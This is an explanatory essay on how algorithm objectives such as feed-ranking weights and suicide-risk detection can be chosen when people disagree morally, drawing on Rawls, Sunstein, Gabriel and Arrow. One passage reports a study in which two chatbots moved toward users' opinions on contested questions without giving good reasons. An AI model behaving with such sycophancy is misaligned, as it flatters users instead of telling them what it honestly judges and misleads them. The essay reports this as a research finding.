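# Choosing shared objectives for algorithms when people disagree about what is good

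## What an algorithm's objective is and where agreement about it can fail

An algorithm's objective is the quantity that its makers build or train it to increase or decrease. Companies that run social media feeds usually train their algorithms to raise clicks, replies and time spent. Algorithms that answer questions or flag people who may be in danger also have objectives, whether or not anyone chose them carefully. The people affected by these algorithms disagree about what a good result would be.

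One response is to aim at outcomes that people with very different values all want, such as fewer people harming themselves. Philosophers have worked out how people might agree on such an outcome without agreeing on a moral theory. To make the outcome an algorithm's objective, somebody has to turn it into quantities that a computer can calculate, and people who agree on the outcome can disagree about how to do that. This is easiest to see in feeds, because the arithmetic is simple and engineers have described it publicly.

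### How a ranking algorithm orders a feed

A ranking algorithm chooses which items a person sees and in what order. It is the core of a recommender system, the software that picks posts, songs, news stories or products for each user. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022), a synthesis by researchers from universities, companies and civil society groups, describes a design that most large systems roughly share. Moderators and automatic filters first remove items that break the platform's rules. A fast, crude search then narrows the remaining items, which may number in the billions, to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. A model scores each candidate for the user, and the highest-scoring items go to the top. Many systems make one more pass to prevent, for example, ten posts on the same subject from appearing in a row.

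The score usually combines several predictions. For each post the model estimates the chance that this user will click on it, save it, reply to it, hide it and so on, and the system adds the estimates up after multiplying each by a number that engineers have set:

score = w1·m1 + w2·m2 + w3·m3 + ...

Each m is a measure and each w is its weight. A larger weight makes a measure count more, and a negative weight moves a post down the feed.

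Suppose a feed holds three posts and uses two measures. The first, m1, is the predicted chance that the reader will reply. The second, m2, is the predicted chance that the reader would say the post was worth their time if asked.

| Post | m1 (reply) | m2 (worth the time) | Score if w1 = 4, w2 = 1 | Score if w1 = 1, w2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument about a local politician | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
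| Report on a school closure | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| A friend's news after an operation | 0.10 | 0.60 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

With a weight of 4 on replies, the argument scores 4 × 0.30 + 1 × 0.20 = 1.4 and leads the feed, and the friend's news comes last. With a weight of 2, all three posts tie at 0.8, and with a weight of 1, the order reverses. The posts, the reader and the predictions are the same in both columns. Only the ratio between the weights affects the order here, so multiplying both by ten would not change it.

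Real systems have more terms. In August 2026 the social network X released the code behind its main feed, including the weights for different signals, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's account of that code, counted about sixty predictions for every post. A like had a weight of 0.5 and a reply a weight of 5, or 20 if the post was original and its author and the reader followed each other. Each weight multiplies the predicted chance of an action rather than a count of actions, so a popular claim that one user's report of a post cancels 468 likes is wrong. The published weights also go out of date quickly. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, by Mick, a user who follows the releases, reports that the weight on a predicted "not interested" had moved from −43.2 to −55.72 by December. Outsiders cannot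 confirm that X runs exactly the code it publishes.

Experiments cannot determine the right weights. Zhou, He and colleagues (2026), engineers at the image-sharing site Pinterest, say in *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* that there is no "correct" setting to discover. Teams typically try out weights in offline analyses and live tests, argue over which metrics they want to change, and apply the winning set to everyone, which often takes weeks or months. The Pinterest engineers automated part of this. For each visit, their system picks one of 49 combinations of two weights, one on saving images and the other on viewing images related to one already open. It also produces a curve of the best available trade-offs between those two activities. Managers then choose a point on the curve. They can see how many views they would lose for an extra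 save, but they still have to decide whether the gain is worth the loss.

Engineers can also set a limit, or constraint, outside the weighted sum. Stray and colleagues describe numerical "guardrails" that cap how far any later change to a product may reduce a protected measure, such as the political diversity of the news it recommends. A weighted sum lets a big enough gain in replies make up for a loss in anything else, but a constraint rules out any loss beyond the cap, however large the gain.

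### Measures that stand in for something else

Replies are a proxy measure, something countable that stands in for an outcome nobody can observe directly. The 2022 synthesis defines engagement, the family of measures most feeds rely on, as behaviour in the ordinary use of a platform that people think correlates with value to the user, the platform or someone else. The correlation can fail for mundane reasons. For example, if older people read more slowly, a system that treats reading time as a sign of satisfaction will overestimate how well it serves them. The correlation can also fail because the measure is being optimised, an effect known as Goodhart's law. Once test scores decide which pupils move up a year, teachers teach to the test, and the scores become a less reliable measure of what pupils have learned.

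Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study in which researchers asked 715 X users about their values, then compared the feed of accounts each user had chosen to follow with the feed X's algorithm assembled. The algorithm was more likely to boost posts that conflicted with a user's stated values than posts that matched them. People reply to what annoys them, and the algorithm counts the reply as interest. A questionnaire is also a proxy, and respondents tend to give answers that others would approve of. The study shows that two reasonable proxies for what a person wants can favor different posts, but not that stated values are more accurate than clicks. A designer has to choose between the two or combine them.

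### How companies put a value into a system

*What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual procedure, based on cases at Facebook, Twitter, Spotify and other companies. Designers identify an outcome, define a way to measure it, and adjust the system. Clickbait, a headline that promises more than the article or video delivers, was among the earliest problems handled this way.

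Early recommenders often ranked items by how likely people were to click on them, which rewarded striking titles regardless of the content. Designers identified the problem when they noticed the pattern, for instance that people were opening misleading videos and soon leaving, and named and defined it.

To operationalise an aim is to turn it into a procedure that labels or measures instances of it. To identify clickbait, companies first tried simple formulas. Yahoo and Facebook used the time a person spent on a page before going back to the list they had clicked from, and Facebook also compared how often people clicked on a post with how often they shared it. These formulas missed too much, so Facebook and the news app Flipboard then trained classifiers, models that learn to recognise clickbait from hand-labelled examples.

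Engineers can adjust for clickbait by adding its prevalence to what the model learns to minimise, by favouring product changes that happen to reduce it, or by removing or demoting individual items as the feed loads. In the weighted sum, the simplest adjustment is to add another m with a negative weight.

Clickbait was an easy case because almost nobody defends it, but the hand-written formulas still failed to handle it. With hateful posts and misinformation, even the definitions are politically disputed, and Stray and colleagues note that a decision to demote such material has to balance possible harm against local law and freedom of expression. Fixes can also cause new harm. A company that stops rewarding clicks and starts rewarding time in the app may get less clickbait but more compulsive use, which is harder to measure.

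### Who gets to notice a problem

In the same 2021 paper, Stray and colleagues hold that no single definition of value fits every recommender system, because defining value is partly an unsolved philosophical problem, people in a plural society disagree politically, and what counts as valuable varies a great deal with context. They also hold that many values are widely shared, and that useful instruments for assessing human outcomes already exist, such as the well-being surveys that governments use to make policy. These positions are consistent only if people can agree on a value while disagreeing about its definition. Well-being is a fair test of this, and the 2022 synthesis reports little consensus on how to define it.

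Their complaint about industry practice concerns the first of the three steps. Companies fix the problems their designers notice, and designers notice what affects them and their social circles. The designers' moral views therefore determine much of the objective before anyone sets a weight. This is an inference from how the process works, and the paper includes no count of problems that went unnoticed. It is still plausible, because a harm that nobody at the company has identified has no measure and so can't be included in the sum.

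Users can set the weights themselves instead of leaving them to designers. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, using nineteen values from a well-known theory in psychology, including caring, achievement and pleasure. A language model labelled the values that each post expressed, users said how much each value should count, and the system reordered their own X feeds to match. In two experiments, with 141 and 250 participants, people could tell the reordered feed from the ordinary one, though less easily when they had adjusted several values at once. The average similarity between the two orderings was 0.06, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

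Letting users set their own weights suits matters of taste, but it does less for an outcome like reducing self-harm. Most users never use the controls that platforms offer, according to the 2022 synthesis, and some will choose settings that hurt them or other people. Users also care about what others see, which is why they report posts they could have scrolled past. Somebody has to choose on behalf of a group for outcomes like these.

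The group can take part in choosing. Stray and colleagues point to a volunteer food delivery service whose drivers, donors, recipients and staff each helped build a model of their own preferences. In a vote on how to share out deliveries, each model ranked the options, and each option earned points for its place in each ranking. The researchers who ran the project reported a better distribution of food and a stronger sense of fairness. Designing such a vote still involves moral choices. As Stray and colleagues point out in the 2022 synthesis, someone must decide what goes to the vote, whose votes count, and which rights no majority may override.

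### Where people who want the same outcome part ways

People who agree on an outcome can still disagree about what it means, how to measure it, how much weight to give it relative to other things, and which methods of pursuing it are acceptable. Disputes over meaning and measurement concern the m's in the formula, and disputes over weight concern the w's. Disputes over methods often concern things outside the formula, namely what a company may do to collect a measure or act on a score.

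First, people can mean different things by the same objective. Three people may all want to reduce self-harm, but one may mean only suicide attempts, another may include injury without any wish to die, and the third may add eating disorders. These differences can stay hidden until someone has to write instructions for the raters who label examples. Low rater agreement, where people who judge the same item independently reach different verdicts, is sometimes due to carelessness and sometimes to a real dispute that the instructions left unresolved. When the dispute is real, a classifier's accuracy is hard to measure because there is no settled answer to compare it with.

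People who agree on a definition can still disagree about which measure to use. Hospital records, anonymous surveys and counts of worrying posts could each show a different trend in self-harm. A campaign that persuades more people to seek treatment, for example, could raise the hospital figure even as fewer people harm themselves. According to the 2022 synthesis, two measures may track an outcome equally well and still not be interchangeable, because the people affected accept one as legitimate and distrust the other.

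Disagreements about priorities show up in the weights an algorithm gives to different goals. Two people may both want fewer people to harm themselves but disagree about how much privacy everyone else should give up for it. Stray and colleagues describe this conflict more generally, noting that respect for privacy suggests a platform should not try to infer whether a user has a particular disease, even though early help might benefit that user. People must also decide how readily a system should flag someone as at risk. Flagging more readily finds more of those in danger but also produces more false positives, people who are flagged although they are not at risk. How many false alarms to accept to avoid one missed case depends on priorities, and a more accurate model reduces this tradeoff but does not settle it. Commercial interests also affect priorities. *De-centering the (Traditional) User*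 (Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2025) traces how each party to a recommender system moves from values to goals to measures. In its hypothetical music service, the operator earns more by promoting stars, while lesser-known artists need exposure to find an audience.

Finally, somebody can accept the definition, the measure and the priority and still object to the method. A person who wants fewer people to harm themselves may welcome a helpline notice next to search results but object strongly to a company quietly hiding posts from users it has judged to be fragile. Stray and colleagues ask whether a platform may, or must, override someone's stated wish to watch dieting videos if it can infer that the person has an eating disorder and research indicates that such videos lead to bad outcomes for people like them. They leave the question open. Giving the method less weight will often fail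 to satisfy objectors, because many of them want a constraint that rules it out.

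## Principles that people with different moral views can accept

People can want less self-harm for different reasons. One person may believe that life is sacred, another may want to reduce suffering, and a third may have no moral theory but care about the people involved. Writers on AI have drawn on two accounts of how such people can still agree, one by the philosopher John Rawls and the other by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein.

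### Agreeing for different reasons

People in a free society hold conflicting religious, philosophical and moral doctrines, and Rawls (1987), in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, expected this to continue. A state could keep everyone loyal to a single doctrine only by oppression. Rawls therefore looked for principles of justice that applied only to a society's main institutions and that people could accept without giving up their own doctrines. People with opposing doctrines have an overlapping consensus when they accept the same principles, each for their own moral reasons.

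His example has three parties. A religious believer supports basic liberties because her faith teaches toleration. A follower of Kant or Mill supports them because of a wider theory about how people should live. The third party has no wider theory, but supports them because he thinks the political values at stake normally outweigh whatever conflicts with them.

Rawls contrasted this with a modus vivendi, a truce that lasts only as long as the balance of power does. In the sixteenth century, Catholics and Protestants both thought that a ruler should uphold the true religion and suppress heresy, so either side would have stopped tolerating the other once it gained power. Rawls's test for a real consensus is whether each party would keep supporting the principles if it became dominant. A company that works to reduce self-harm only while regulators are watching would fail this test.

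Rawls was writing about democratic constitutions, not products, and he did not assume that an overlapping consensus is always possible. He also held that people need shared rules for assessing evidence, because otherwise they cannot tell whether an institution satisfies their principles. He called an agreement without such rules "worthless". By this standard, people who agree to reduce self-harm have achieved little until they also agree on what evidence would show that it has fallen.

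Rawls hoped that people who disagree about particular cases could agree on abstract principles. Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, was more interested in how people can agree on a case despite disagreeing about principles. In what he calls an incompletely theorised agreement, they accept a result and a modest explanation for it without settling the deeper theory. For example, people may support protecting an endangered species because they feel an obligation to nature, because the species keeps an ecosystem stable, or because it might yield a medicine.

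Sunstein's most detailed example is the US Sentencing Commission, whose seven members had to write guidelines for punishing crimes. Some people urged them to rank crimes by how much punishment each deserved, but the members disagreed about the ranking. Others urged them to choose sentences that would deter crime at a reasonable cost, but no evidence linked small differences in punishment to crime prevention. The commission gave up on both approaches and based its guidelines mainly on average past sentences.

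People can also agree on a general principle without agreeing on what it requires in particular cases. US legislators have created agencies by agreeing that regulation must be "feasible" or "reasonable", leaving people who took no part in the agreement to work out what those words require. A company's leaders make the same kind of agreement if they approve the objective "reduce harm" and leave engineers and raters to decide which posts are harmful. Agreeing to show a helpline notice beside searches about self-harm is closer to what Sunstein recommends, because it settles what to do in a particular case.

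Sunstein thinks agreements on particular cases make losing easier to bear. The losers "lose a decision, but not the world", because nobody has declared their whole moral outlook wrong and they may win next time. Such agreements also suit busy people and leave room for moral views to change.

### Gabriel's fair principles for AI

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, applied Rawls's approach to AI. He argued that designers should look for principles that people with different moral views can regard as fair, instead of looking for the true moral theory to program into machines.

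Gabriel doubts that any existing theory captures the whole truth about morality, because each of the leading Western theories either has implications that most people reject or leaves too much undecided. Even someone who had found the true theory could not convince everyone else with evidence and argument. Building it into powerful technology would therefore mean imposing it on people who reject it, which Gabriel warns could become a form of domination. Some people will dispute the argument's premise that it is wrong to impose even a true morality on others.

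Gabriel describes three routes to fair principles. One is to look for an existing overlapping consensus, and his main candidate is human rights. Some people support these rights because they think life is sacred, others because they see a contract between citizen and state, and others because rights have promoted welfare in practice. Rights against being harmed have wide support, but a designer cannot use them to decide which goals to put first. Rights to receive something, such as health care, give more guidance but have less support. Similarly, nearly everyone can accept that an algorithm must not push a person towards self-harm, but fewer would accept a duty to search everyone's messages for signs of risk.

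Another route is Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own moral beliefs or their place in society, so they cannot favour themselves. Gabriel thinks they would want AI to be safe, would rule out actions that benefit nobody, and might insist that AI help the worst-off most. People choosing a self-harm policy this way would not know whether they were at risk, wrongly flagged, or dependent on frank posts about recovery, but they would still have to weigh these three positions against each other. Rawls thought people behind the veil would protect whoever ended up worst off, whereas the economist John Harsanyi thought they would aim for the highest average welfare.

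Gabriel's remaining approach is social choice, the study of how to combine individual views into a collective decision. A system could continuously add up people's preferences, or people could debate and vote on its principles using one of many existing methods. Gabriel prefers debate and voting, partly because preferences are an unreliable guide to what people want or deserve. For instance, people who have had few opportunities may have learned to expect little.

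Gabriel's 2020 paper offered existing agreement, hypothetical agreement and voting as possible sources of principles. He has since put more weight on the fairness of the process. In *A Matter of Principle?*, a talk based on work with Geoff Keeling, Gabriel (2025) criticises two popular goals for AI: following human intentions, and being helpful, honest and harmless. He argues that both give too little guidance when a system affects several parties, and that neither adequately addresses the need to justify the system's behaviour to them. He concludes that AI should follow whatever principles fair processes produce.

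A fair process may also need real participants. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) discusses the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's distinction between justifications that a thinker works out alone and those addressed to the people affected, who can answer back. Some researchers want AI models to anticipate those people's objections, but simulations by language models have so far fallen short of the standards for deliberation and representation on contested ethical questions.

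### From shared values to shared evils

LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that as a consensus has to include more people, the set of specific preferences they all share shrinks until it is effectively empty. The values that remain, such as justice and welfare, are too vague to serve as an algorithm's objective. Consistent with this, Gabriel reports that a review of 84 documents on AI ethics found them converging on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but differing on what these principles meant, whom they applied to and how to carry them out. Companies had written more of the documents than any other group, and Africa and Latin America had little representation.

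This is a strong argument against a single set of values for every AI system, but a weaker one against an objective for one system. In Sunstein's example, people can agree on a speed limit of 60 miles an hour without agreeing on a theory of punishment. LaCroix also thinks that alignment is easier for systems that have narrow targets and affect few people, such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. A self-harm policy has a fairly narrow target, but it affects a very large and varied public.

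People may also find it easier to agree on what is bad. Popper (1948) argued in *Utopia and Violence* that discussion can produce agreement on a society's worst evils far more easily than on an ideal society, because people experience poverty and disease directly but can only imagine an ideal society. He also held that nobody can settle the ultimate ends of politics scientifically. As *Popper's Critique of Utopianism and Defence of Negative Utilitarianism* (2018) explains, he feared that people with rival ideals would turn to violence because they could not resolve their disputes by argument. He recommended "piecemeal engineering", which *The Politics of Democracy*, a review of his work, describes as reform aimed at the greatest and most visible evils.

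Popper offered this as an observation about politics but did not measure it. People who agree that two things are bad can still disagree about which is worse. Self-harm fits his claim fairly well, although some philosophers dispute whether suicide is always irrational.

In *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), R. N. Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that could destroy humanity instantly and painlessly. Everyone now alive would otherwise suffer at least a little before dying, so if minimising suffering were the whole of morality, the ruler would have a duty to use the weapon. Smart thought most people would rightly call this wicked. According to Simon Knutsson, the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius had published a similar argument in 1955.

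Popper probably never held the theory that R. N. Smart attacked. Smart's brother, the philosopher J. J. C. Smart, wrote in a later paper, also called *Negative utilitarianism*, that it would be uncharitable to read Popper that way. Popper also wanted people to tolerate the tolerant and resist tyranny. R. N. Smart concluded that adding these principles to the theory did not fully remove the conflict. A duty to maximise total happiness has a similar problem, since it could require replacing everyone alive with happier beings.

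### Limits and targets

Smart's argument applies to any system that minimises one quantity and has no other aim. Suppose a company is comparing four designs for a social network, with these invented figures:

| Design | Self-harm linked to the service, per 100,000 people | Everything else people value, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Present service | 20 | 80 |
| Helpline notices and less graphic content | 14 | 75 |
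| Scanning of every private message | 12 | 40 |
| Closing the service | 0 | 0 |

An algorithm that only minimised self-harm would choose to close the service. If the company instead sets a limit of 15 on self-harm and maximises everything else, it will choose the notices, which score 75. The limit on self-harm is then a constraint, and the company can pursue other goals among the designs that meet it.

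With a limit of 12, the company has to scan every message, and with a limit of 10 it has to close the service, as the minimiser did. A limit of zero therefore recreates Smart's problem. A high enough limit avoids it, but the company then has to accept some harm it could have prevented, and people who agree that self-harm is bad may disagree about how much to accept.

A constraint can also limit the system's own actions rather than the total amount of harm. Gabriel notes that many philosophers treat rights this way, as limits on what anyone may do to a person, even for a larger benefit. A chatbot can follow a rule of this kind, such as "Never encourage self-harm", without shutting down or reading private messages. The rule does not specify how much effort the chatbot should spend on helping people. Gabriel adds that the most promising technical method for imposing such limits requires engineers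 to specify them fully in advance, and that systems trained with it tend to respect them only approximately.

### What unanimity can settle

Suppose three groups have to choose between three policies for the network. Policy X leaves it as it is, and more people harm themselves than under the alternatives. Policy Y monitors posts and messages closely so that staff can contact users who seem to be at risk. Policy Z monitors less but removes many more posts about self-harm. Each group scores the policies from 0 to 10:

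| Group and main concern | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, privacy | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| B, open discussion | 0 | 9 | 6 |
| C, protecting children | 2 | 5 | 6 |

All three groups put X last. If the company gives the groups weights a, b and c and adds up their scores, Y beats X by 2a + 9b + 3c and Z beats X by 7a + 6b + 4c. Both sums are positive for any positive weights, so X always loses. The choice between Y and Z does depend on the weights:

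score of Y − score of Z = −5a + 3b − c

With equal weights of 1, the difference is −3 and Z wins. If group B has a weight of 2, Y and Z tie. If it has a weight of 3, the difference is +3 and Y wins.

Adding scores also assumes that a point means the same to every group. If Group B expressed the same opinions on a scale three times as long, Y would win even though nobody's ranking had changed. Without that assumption, the company can use only the rankings. Everyone ranks Y and Z above X, but the groups disagree about whether Y or Z is better. Unanimity therefore gives a partial ordering, a ranking that leaves some pairs of options uncompared.

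The economist Amartya Sen discussed such rankings at length in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970). He distinguished a best option, which is at least as good as every other, from a maximal option, which nothing else beats. In this example, Y and Z are both maximal, but neither is best. The company can reject X without deciding how privacy compares with open discussion, but it needs a further reason to choose between Y and Z.

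Software that acts has to choose one trade-off between competing objectives. A curve of the best available trade-offs, like the one at Pinterest, only postpones that choice, as Spizzirri points out in *The Specification Trap* (2026). When the system acts, it must apply a hidden weighting, choose arbitrarily, or ask a person. Asking a person about every case is too slow for a service with millions of users.

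*The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that builds on Gabriel's 2020 paper, argues that fairness means respecting people's claims in proportion to their strength, and makes a case for some randomness in algorithmic decisions. A lottery could give weaker claims some chance of success, whereas a fixed rule would reject them every time. A lottery would suit allocating a scarce service better than setting a privacy rule that users need to be able to predict.

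Designers cannot assume that a system will respect even unanimous preferences. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) include avoiding options that everyone considers worse in a minimum standard for AI agents, whatever their moral target. They tested nine leading models in three simulated jobs for this and three other properties, including giving the same verdict when a situation is reworded. No model behaved coherently across all three jobs. In one case, rewording alone changed how often a model took an action by 99 percentage points.

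### When majorities form a cycle

A majority vote would settle the choice between Y and Z, because groups A and C both prefer Z. Now add policy W, which requires an age check for every account. Group A dislikes handing over identity documents, group B dislikes removals more than age checks, and group C likes age checks best. Their full rankings are:

| Group | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
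| A | Z | Y | W | X |
| B | Y | W | Z | X |
| C | W | Z | Y | X |

Groups A and C prefer Z to Y, A and B prefer Y to W, and B and C prefer W to Z. Each policy except X loses to another by two votes to one, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. The order of voting then decides the result. If the first vote is between Y and Z, Z wins and then loses to W. If it is between Y and W, the final winner is Z, and if it is between W and Z, the final winner is Y. Giving 3 points for a first place, 2 for a second and 1 for a third also fails to produce a winner, because all three policies get 6 points.

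The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century, and Kenneth Arrow later proved a more general result. With three or more options, no voting rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent collective ranking while meeting three mild conditions. The rule must follow unanimous preferences, compare any two options using only people's rankings of those two, and not let one person dictate the result.

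Despite Arrow's theorem, some votes can give results that aren't arbitrary. If people can place the policies on a single line, say from least to most intrusive, and each prefers policies closer to their own ideal, majority cycles do not occur. Discussion can therefore help by leading people to see the choice in the same terms, even if nobody's ideal changes. Gabriel cites Sen's view that there is probably no perfect way to combine individual values, and concludes that people have to design workable rules and compare their strengths and weaknesses.

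### Values with no common scale

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that some values can't be measured on a common scale. Liberty, equality and mercy can conflict, and a person may have to sacrifice something important whichever they choose. Spizzirri takes this to mean that a moderation system can't learn the correct weights for free expression, safety, cultural sensitivity and accuracy, however much data its designers collect, because no correct weights exist.

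Philosophers often test whether two options are equally good by imagining a small improvement to one of them. Suppose someone cannot say which of a company's two policies, Y or Z, is better, and the company then makes the monitoring in Y slightly less intrusive. If the policies had been equal, Y should now be better. Many people would still be unable to choose, which suggests that the policies were not equal. Defenders of a common scale can reply that the policies were close in value and the person was only uncertain which was better.

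Berlin's argument doesn't affect the rejection of X, since every group ranked it lowest by its own standards. But it means that a weight between Y and Z is somebody's decision, which that person should be able to defend to people who would have decided differently. Sunstein agrees that human goods are too varied for a single scale and recommends looking closely at particular cases. Courts can do this, but a ranking algorithm makes too many decisions for people to consider each one.

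### Keeping disagreement visible

A system built around shared objectives may hide the disputes that remain. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) raise this problem for chatbots in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*. A chatbot that agrees with each user may express a wide range of views overall, but no user meets an opposing one. Vishwarupe and colleagues want chatbots to admit the limits of a view, point out conflicts between values, and change position only when someone gives them a reason. In a small test of 298 cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o both tended to move towards the user's opinion on contested questions and seldom gave good reasons for doing so. Newer models have since replaced both.

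Sunstein sees more value in silence. People sometimes avoid discussing a deep disagreement out of respect for each other, and he thinks judges should avoid attacking anyone's basic convictions if a case doesn't require it. His advice works best when everyone can accept the result. When the groups have to choose between Y and Z, silence would keep group B from learning that its objections had been overruled. The company can keep the shared aim of reducing self-harm and still publish the weights it chose and the case against them.

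### Whether agreement carries moral authority

People with different moral views have sometimes agreed on terrible things. In Rawls's example, sixteenth-century Catholics and Protestants both held that rulers should suppress heresy, and each side could support this from its own doctrine. Sunstein admits that the Sentencing Commission may have built past ignorance or prejudice into its guidelines by relying on average sentences. Gabriel warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality, because people in the past accepted serious injustices and people today may be doing the same.

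Defenders of consensus can answer that many unjust agreements left out the people who suffered under them. Enslaved people, for example, had no say in the laws that permitted slavery. Rawls and Gabriel start from the premise that people are free and equal, so they would not consider an agreement among slaveholders fair. But this answer relies on a moral standard that does not come from agreement, and someone who rejects equality can reject that standard too. It also does not cover people who accept their own mistreatment because they have never known anything better.

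Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. To them, consensus is at most evidence that a claim is true. If people from separate traditions reach the same conclusion through different reasoning, that is some reason to think the conclusion is true, but the evidence is weaker if they share a bias or copied one another. A realist who found a strong argument against a popular policy could consistently say that everyone else was wrong.

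Anti-realists, who deny that there are moral facts of this kind, interpret consensus in several ways. Some value it because it helps people cooperate. Others think a principle is correct if people would accept it under fair conditions, so they give hypothetical agreement more authority than an actual vote. An anti-realist can also oppose a consensus by appealing to values its supporters hold or by defending different ones.

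Rawls avoided choosing between these positions and let citizens regard shared principles as either true or reasonable. Gabriel thinks the dispute matters little for AI in practice, because designers can only give a system people's beliefs about value, whether or not those beliefs reflect moral facts. The two sides could still disagree about when an expert's argument should override a popular view.

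Agreement can also give a decision legitimacy, meaning that people have reason to accept it as binding even if they think it mistaken. A company could privately write an excellent self-harm policy and still have no right to impose it on a billion users, while a fair vote could produce a poor policy. MINT's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025) summarises an argument by Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov about three current alignment methods: crowdsourcing, training on human ratings, and training on written principles. They concluded that where reasonable people disagree, none of these methods gives enough reason to believe that an AI's controversial answers are right, or enough authority to impose them.

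## Detecting suicide risk on Facebook

In 2017 Facebook began using machine learning to find posts by people who might be at risk of suicide. Preventing suicide has wide support, and Facebook staff reported that several prevention organisations had urged the company to help. Some philosophers accept the system's objective but want stronger safeguards, while others argue that the objective is not fully shared, because some wishes to die are reasonable.

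### How the system worked

Facebook had long relied on users to report worrying posts, but users missed many of them or reported them too late. In March 2017, the company began a limited test in the United States of software that picked out posts nobody had reported (Facebook, *Building a Safer Community With New Suicide Prevention Tools*, 2017). That November, Rosen announced in *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* (2017) that the company was extending the system to other countries, though not to the European Union.

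Facebook (2018) later published its engineers' account of how they built the detection system. They first searched for words and phrases that experts associate with suicide. This produced too many false positives, because people use the same words in jokes and exaggerations, such as complaints about homework.

The engineers then trained a classifier on posts that users had reported, using Facebook reviewers' verdicts as labels. Confirmed cases were scarce, and harmless posts of every kind vastly outnumbered them. As Card (2018) explains in *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention*, the breakthrough came when the team took its negative examples only from posts that users had reported and reviewers had cleared. Many of these were the jokes and exaggerations that had caused the trouble, so the classifier could learn how they differed from real distress.

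The first version cut each post into chunks of varying length. A chunk had a positive weight if it appeared much more often in confirmed cases than in cleared ones, and a negative weight if it appeared much less often. For example, if "so much homework" had a weight of −0.8 and "saying goodbye" had a weight of +0.6, a post containing both would score −0.2. The score is a weighted sum like the one that orders a feed, but its weights come from reviewers' past decisions rather than a manager's choice.

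A second classifier scored the comments under the post, since friends who write "Are you OK?" often have reason to worry. A random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, combined the two scores with details such as the hour, the day of the week and whose timeline the post was on. If the combined score was high enough, the post went to a reviewer. The engineers later added neural networks that could match words with similar meanings, even across languages, which helped where there were few confirmed cases. They trained one of these networks on comments from the most urgent cases, where friends tended to ask where the person was, while friends commenting on less urgent posts were more likely to offer to chat.

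*Ethics and artificial intelligence* (Pawson, Muriello and colleagues, 2018), a paper by Facebook staff, discusses the competing values the team had to balance. The philosophers Kennedy and Ramirez report in *Suicide, Social Media, and Artificial Intelligence* that, in one decision about privacy, the team used only features of the post and the reactions to it, and left out anything tied to the individual user.

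A trained reviewer read each flagged post and could dismiss it or show its author support options, such as a helpline number and a prompt to contact a friend. If the danger seemed imminent, Facebook could ask local emergency services to visit the person, which it calls a wellness check. Software also sorted the reviewers' queue by urgency, and Rosen reported that the posts it moved up reached local authorities twice as quickly as others.

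The classifier was trained to predict a reviewer's verdict on a post, which is a proxy for risk. If reviewers consistently misread a dialect or a style of humour, the classifier will tend to repeat the mistake. Facebook counted over 100 wellness checks in the first month and over 1,000 by September 2018, but these figures measure how often it called for help, not how many deaths the visits prevented. D'Hotman, Loh and Savulescu (2020), in *AI-enabled suicide prediction tools*, noted that the company had released no data on effectiveness.

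### Where the system runs now

Meta, Facebook's parent company, still uses the technology. Its current guide, *Suicide prevention*, describes automated detection on Facebook and Instagram "in many countries", followed by human review. Meta (2026) counted more than 19,000 referrals to emergency services worldwide in 2025. That total may include referrals for posts that users reported, so it does not show how much automated detection has grown. The company is also building a way to alert emergency services about conversations with its chatbot, Meta AI.

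The EU is excluded because of data protection law. In The Independent's *Instagram adds new self-harm tools that can automatically detect dangerous content* (2020), Tara Hopkins, Instagram's policy director in Europe, said that a regulator might consider a reviewer's decision about whether to send someone support a "mental health assessment". EU law gives such data extra protection. The company therefore used its combination of software and human review in the EU only when a user had reported the post. Facebook had raised the matter with the Irish regulator in early 2019, according to The Journal, an Irish news site. From November 2020 its software in the EU reduced the visibility of posts that probably broke the rules, without passing them to reviewers.

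British users came under the full system in 2022. In an update to Mosseri (2020), *An important step towards better protecting our community in Europe*, the head of Instagram wrote that detections in the UK now went to reviewers, as they did everywhere outside the EU. If someone in Belfast wrote a post that nobody reported, a reviewer they had never met could now read it and get them help, but this could not happen for someone in Dublin.

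### Why most flags can be mistaken

Suppose a service has 1,000,000 users, of whom 100 are at serious risk. Its software flags 80 per cent of the people at risk and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else:

correct flags = 100 × 0.80 = 80

mistaken flags = 999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

The software flags about 1,080 people, and only 7 per cent of them are at risk. It wrongly flags just one in every thousand people who are not at risk, but there are nearly 10,000 such people for every person who is. It also misses 20 of the people at risk.

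These invented error rates are optimistic. Stuff, a South African technology site, reports on a review of 56 studies in which AI models identified 66 per cent of people who went on to have a suicide outcome and cleared 87 per cent of those who did not. Among the million users, a model with those rates would flag 66 people correctly and about 130,000 by mistake. In a clinic where 100 of 1,000 patients were at risk, it would flag 66 correctly and 117 by mistake. A doctor might find the model useful in that clinic, but nobody could send help to 130,000 people who did not need it.

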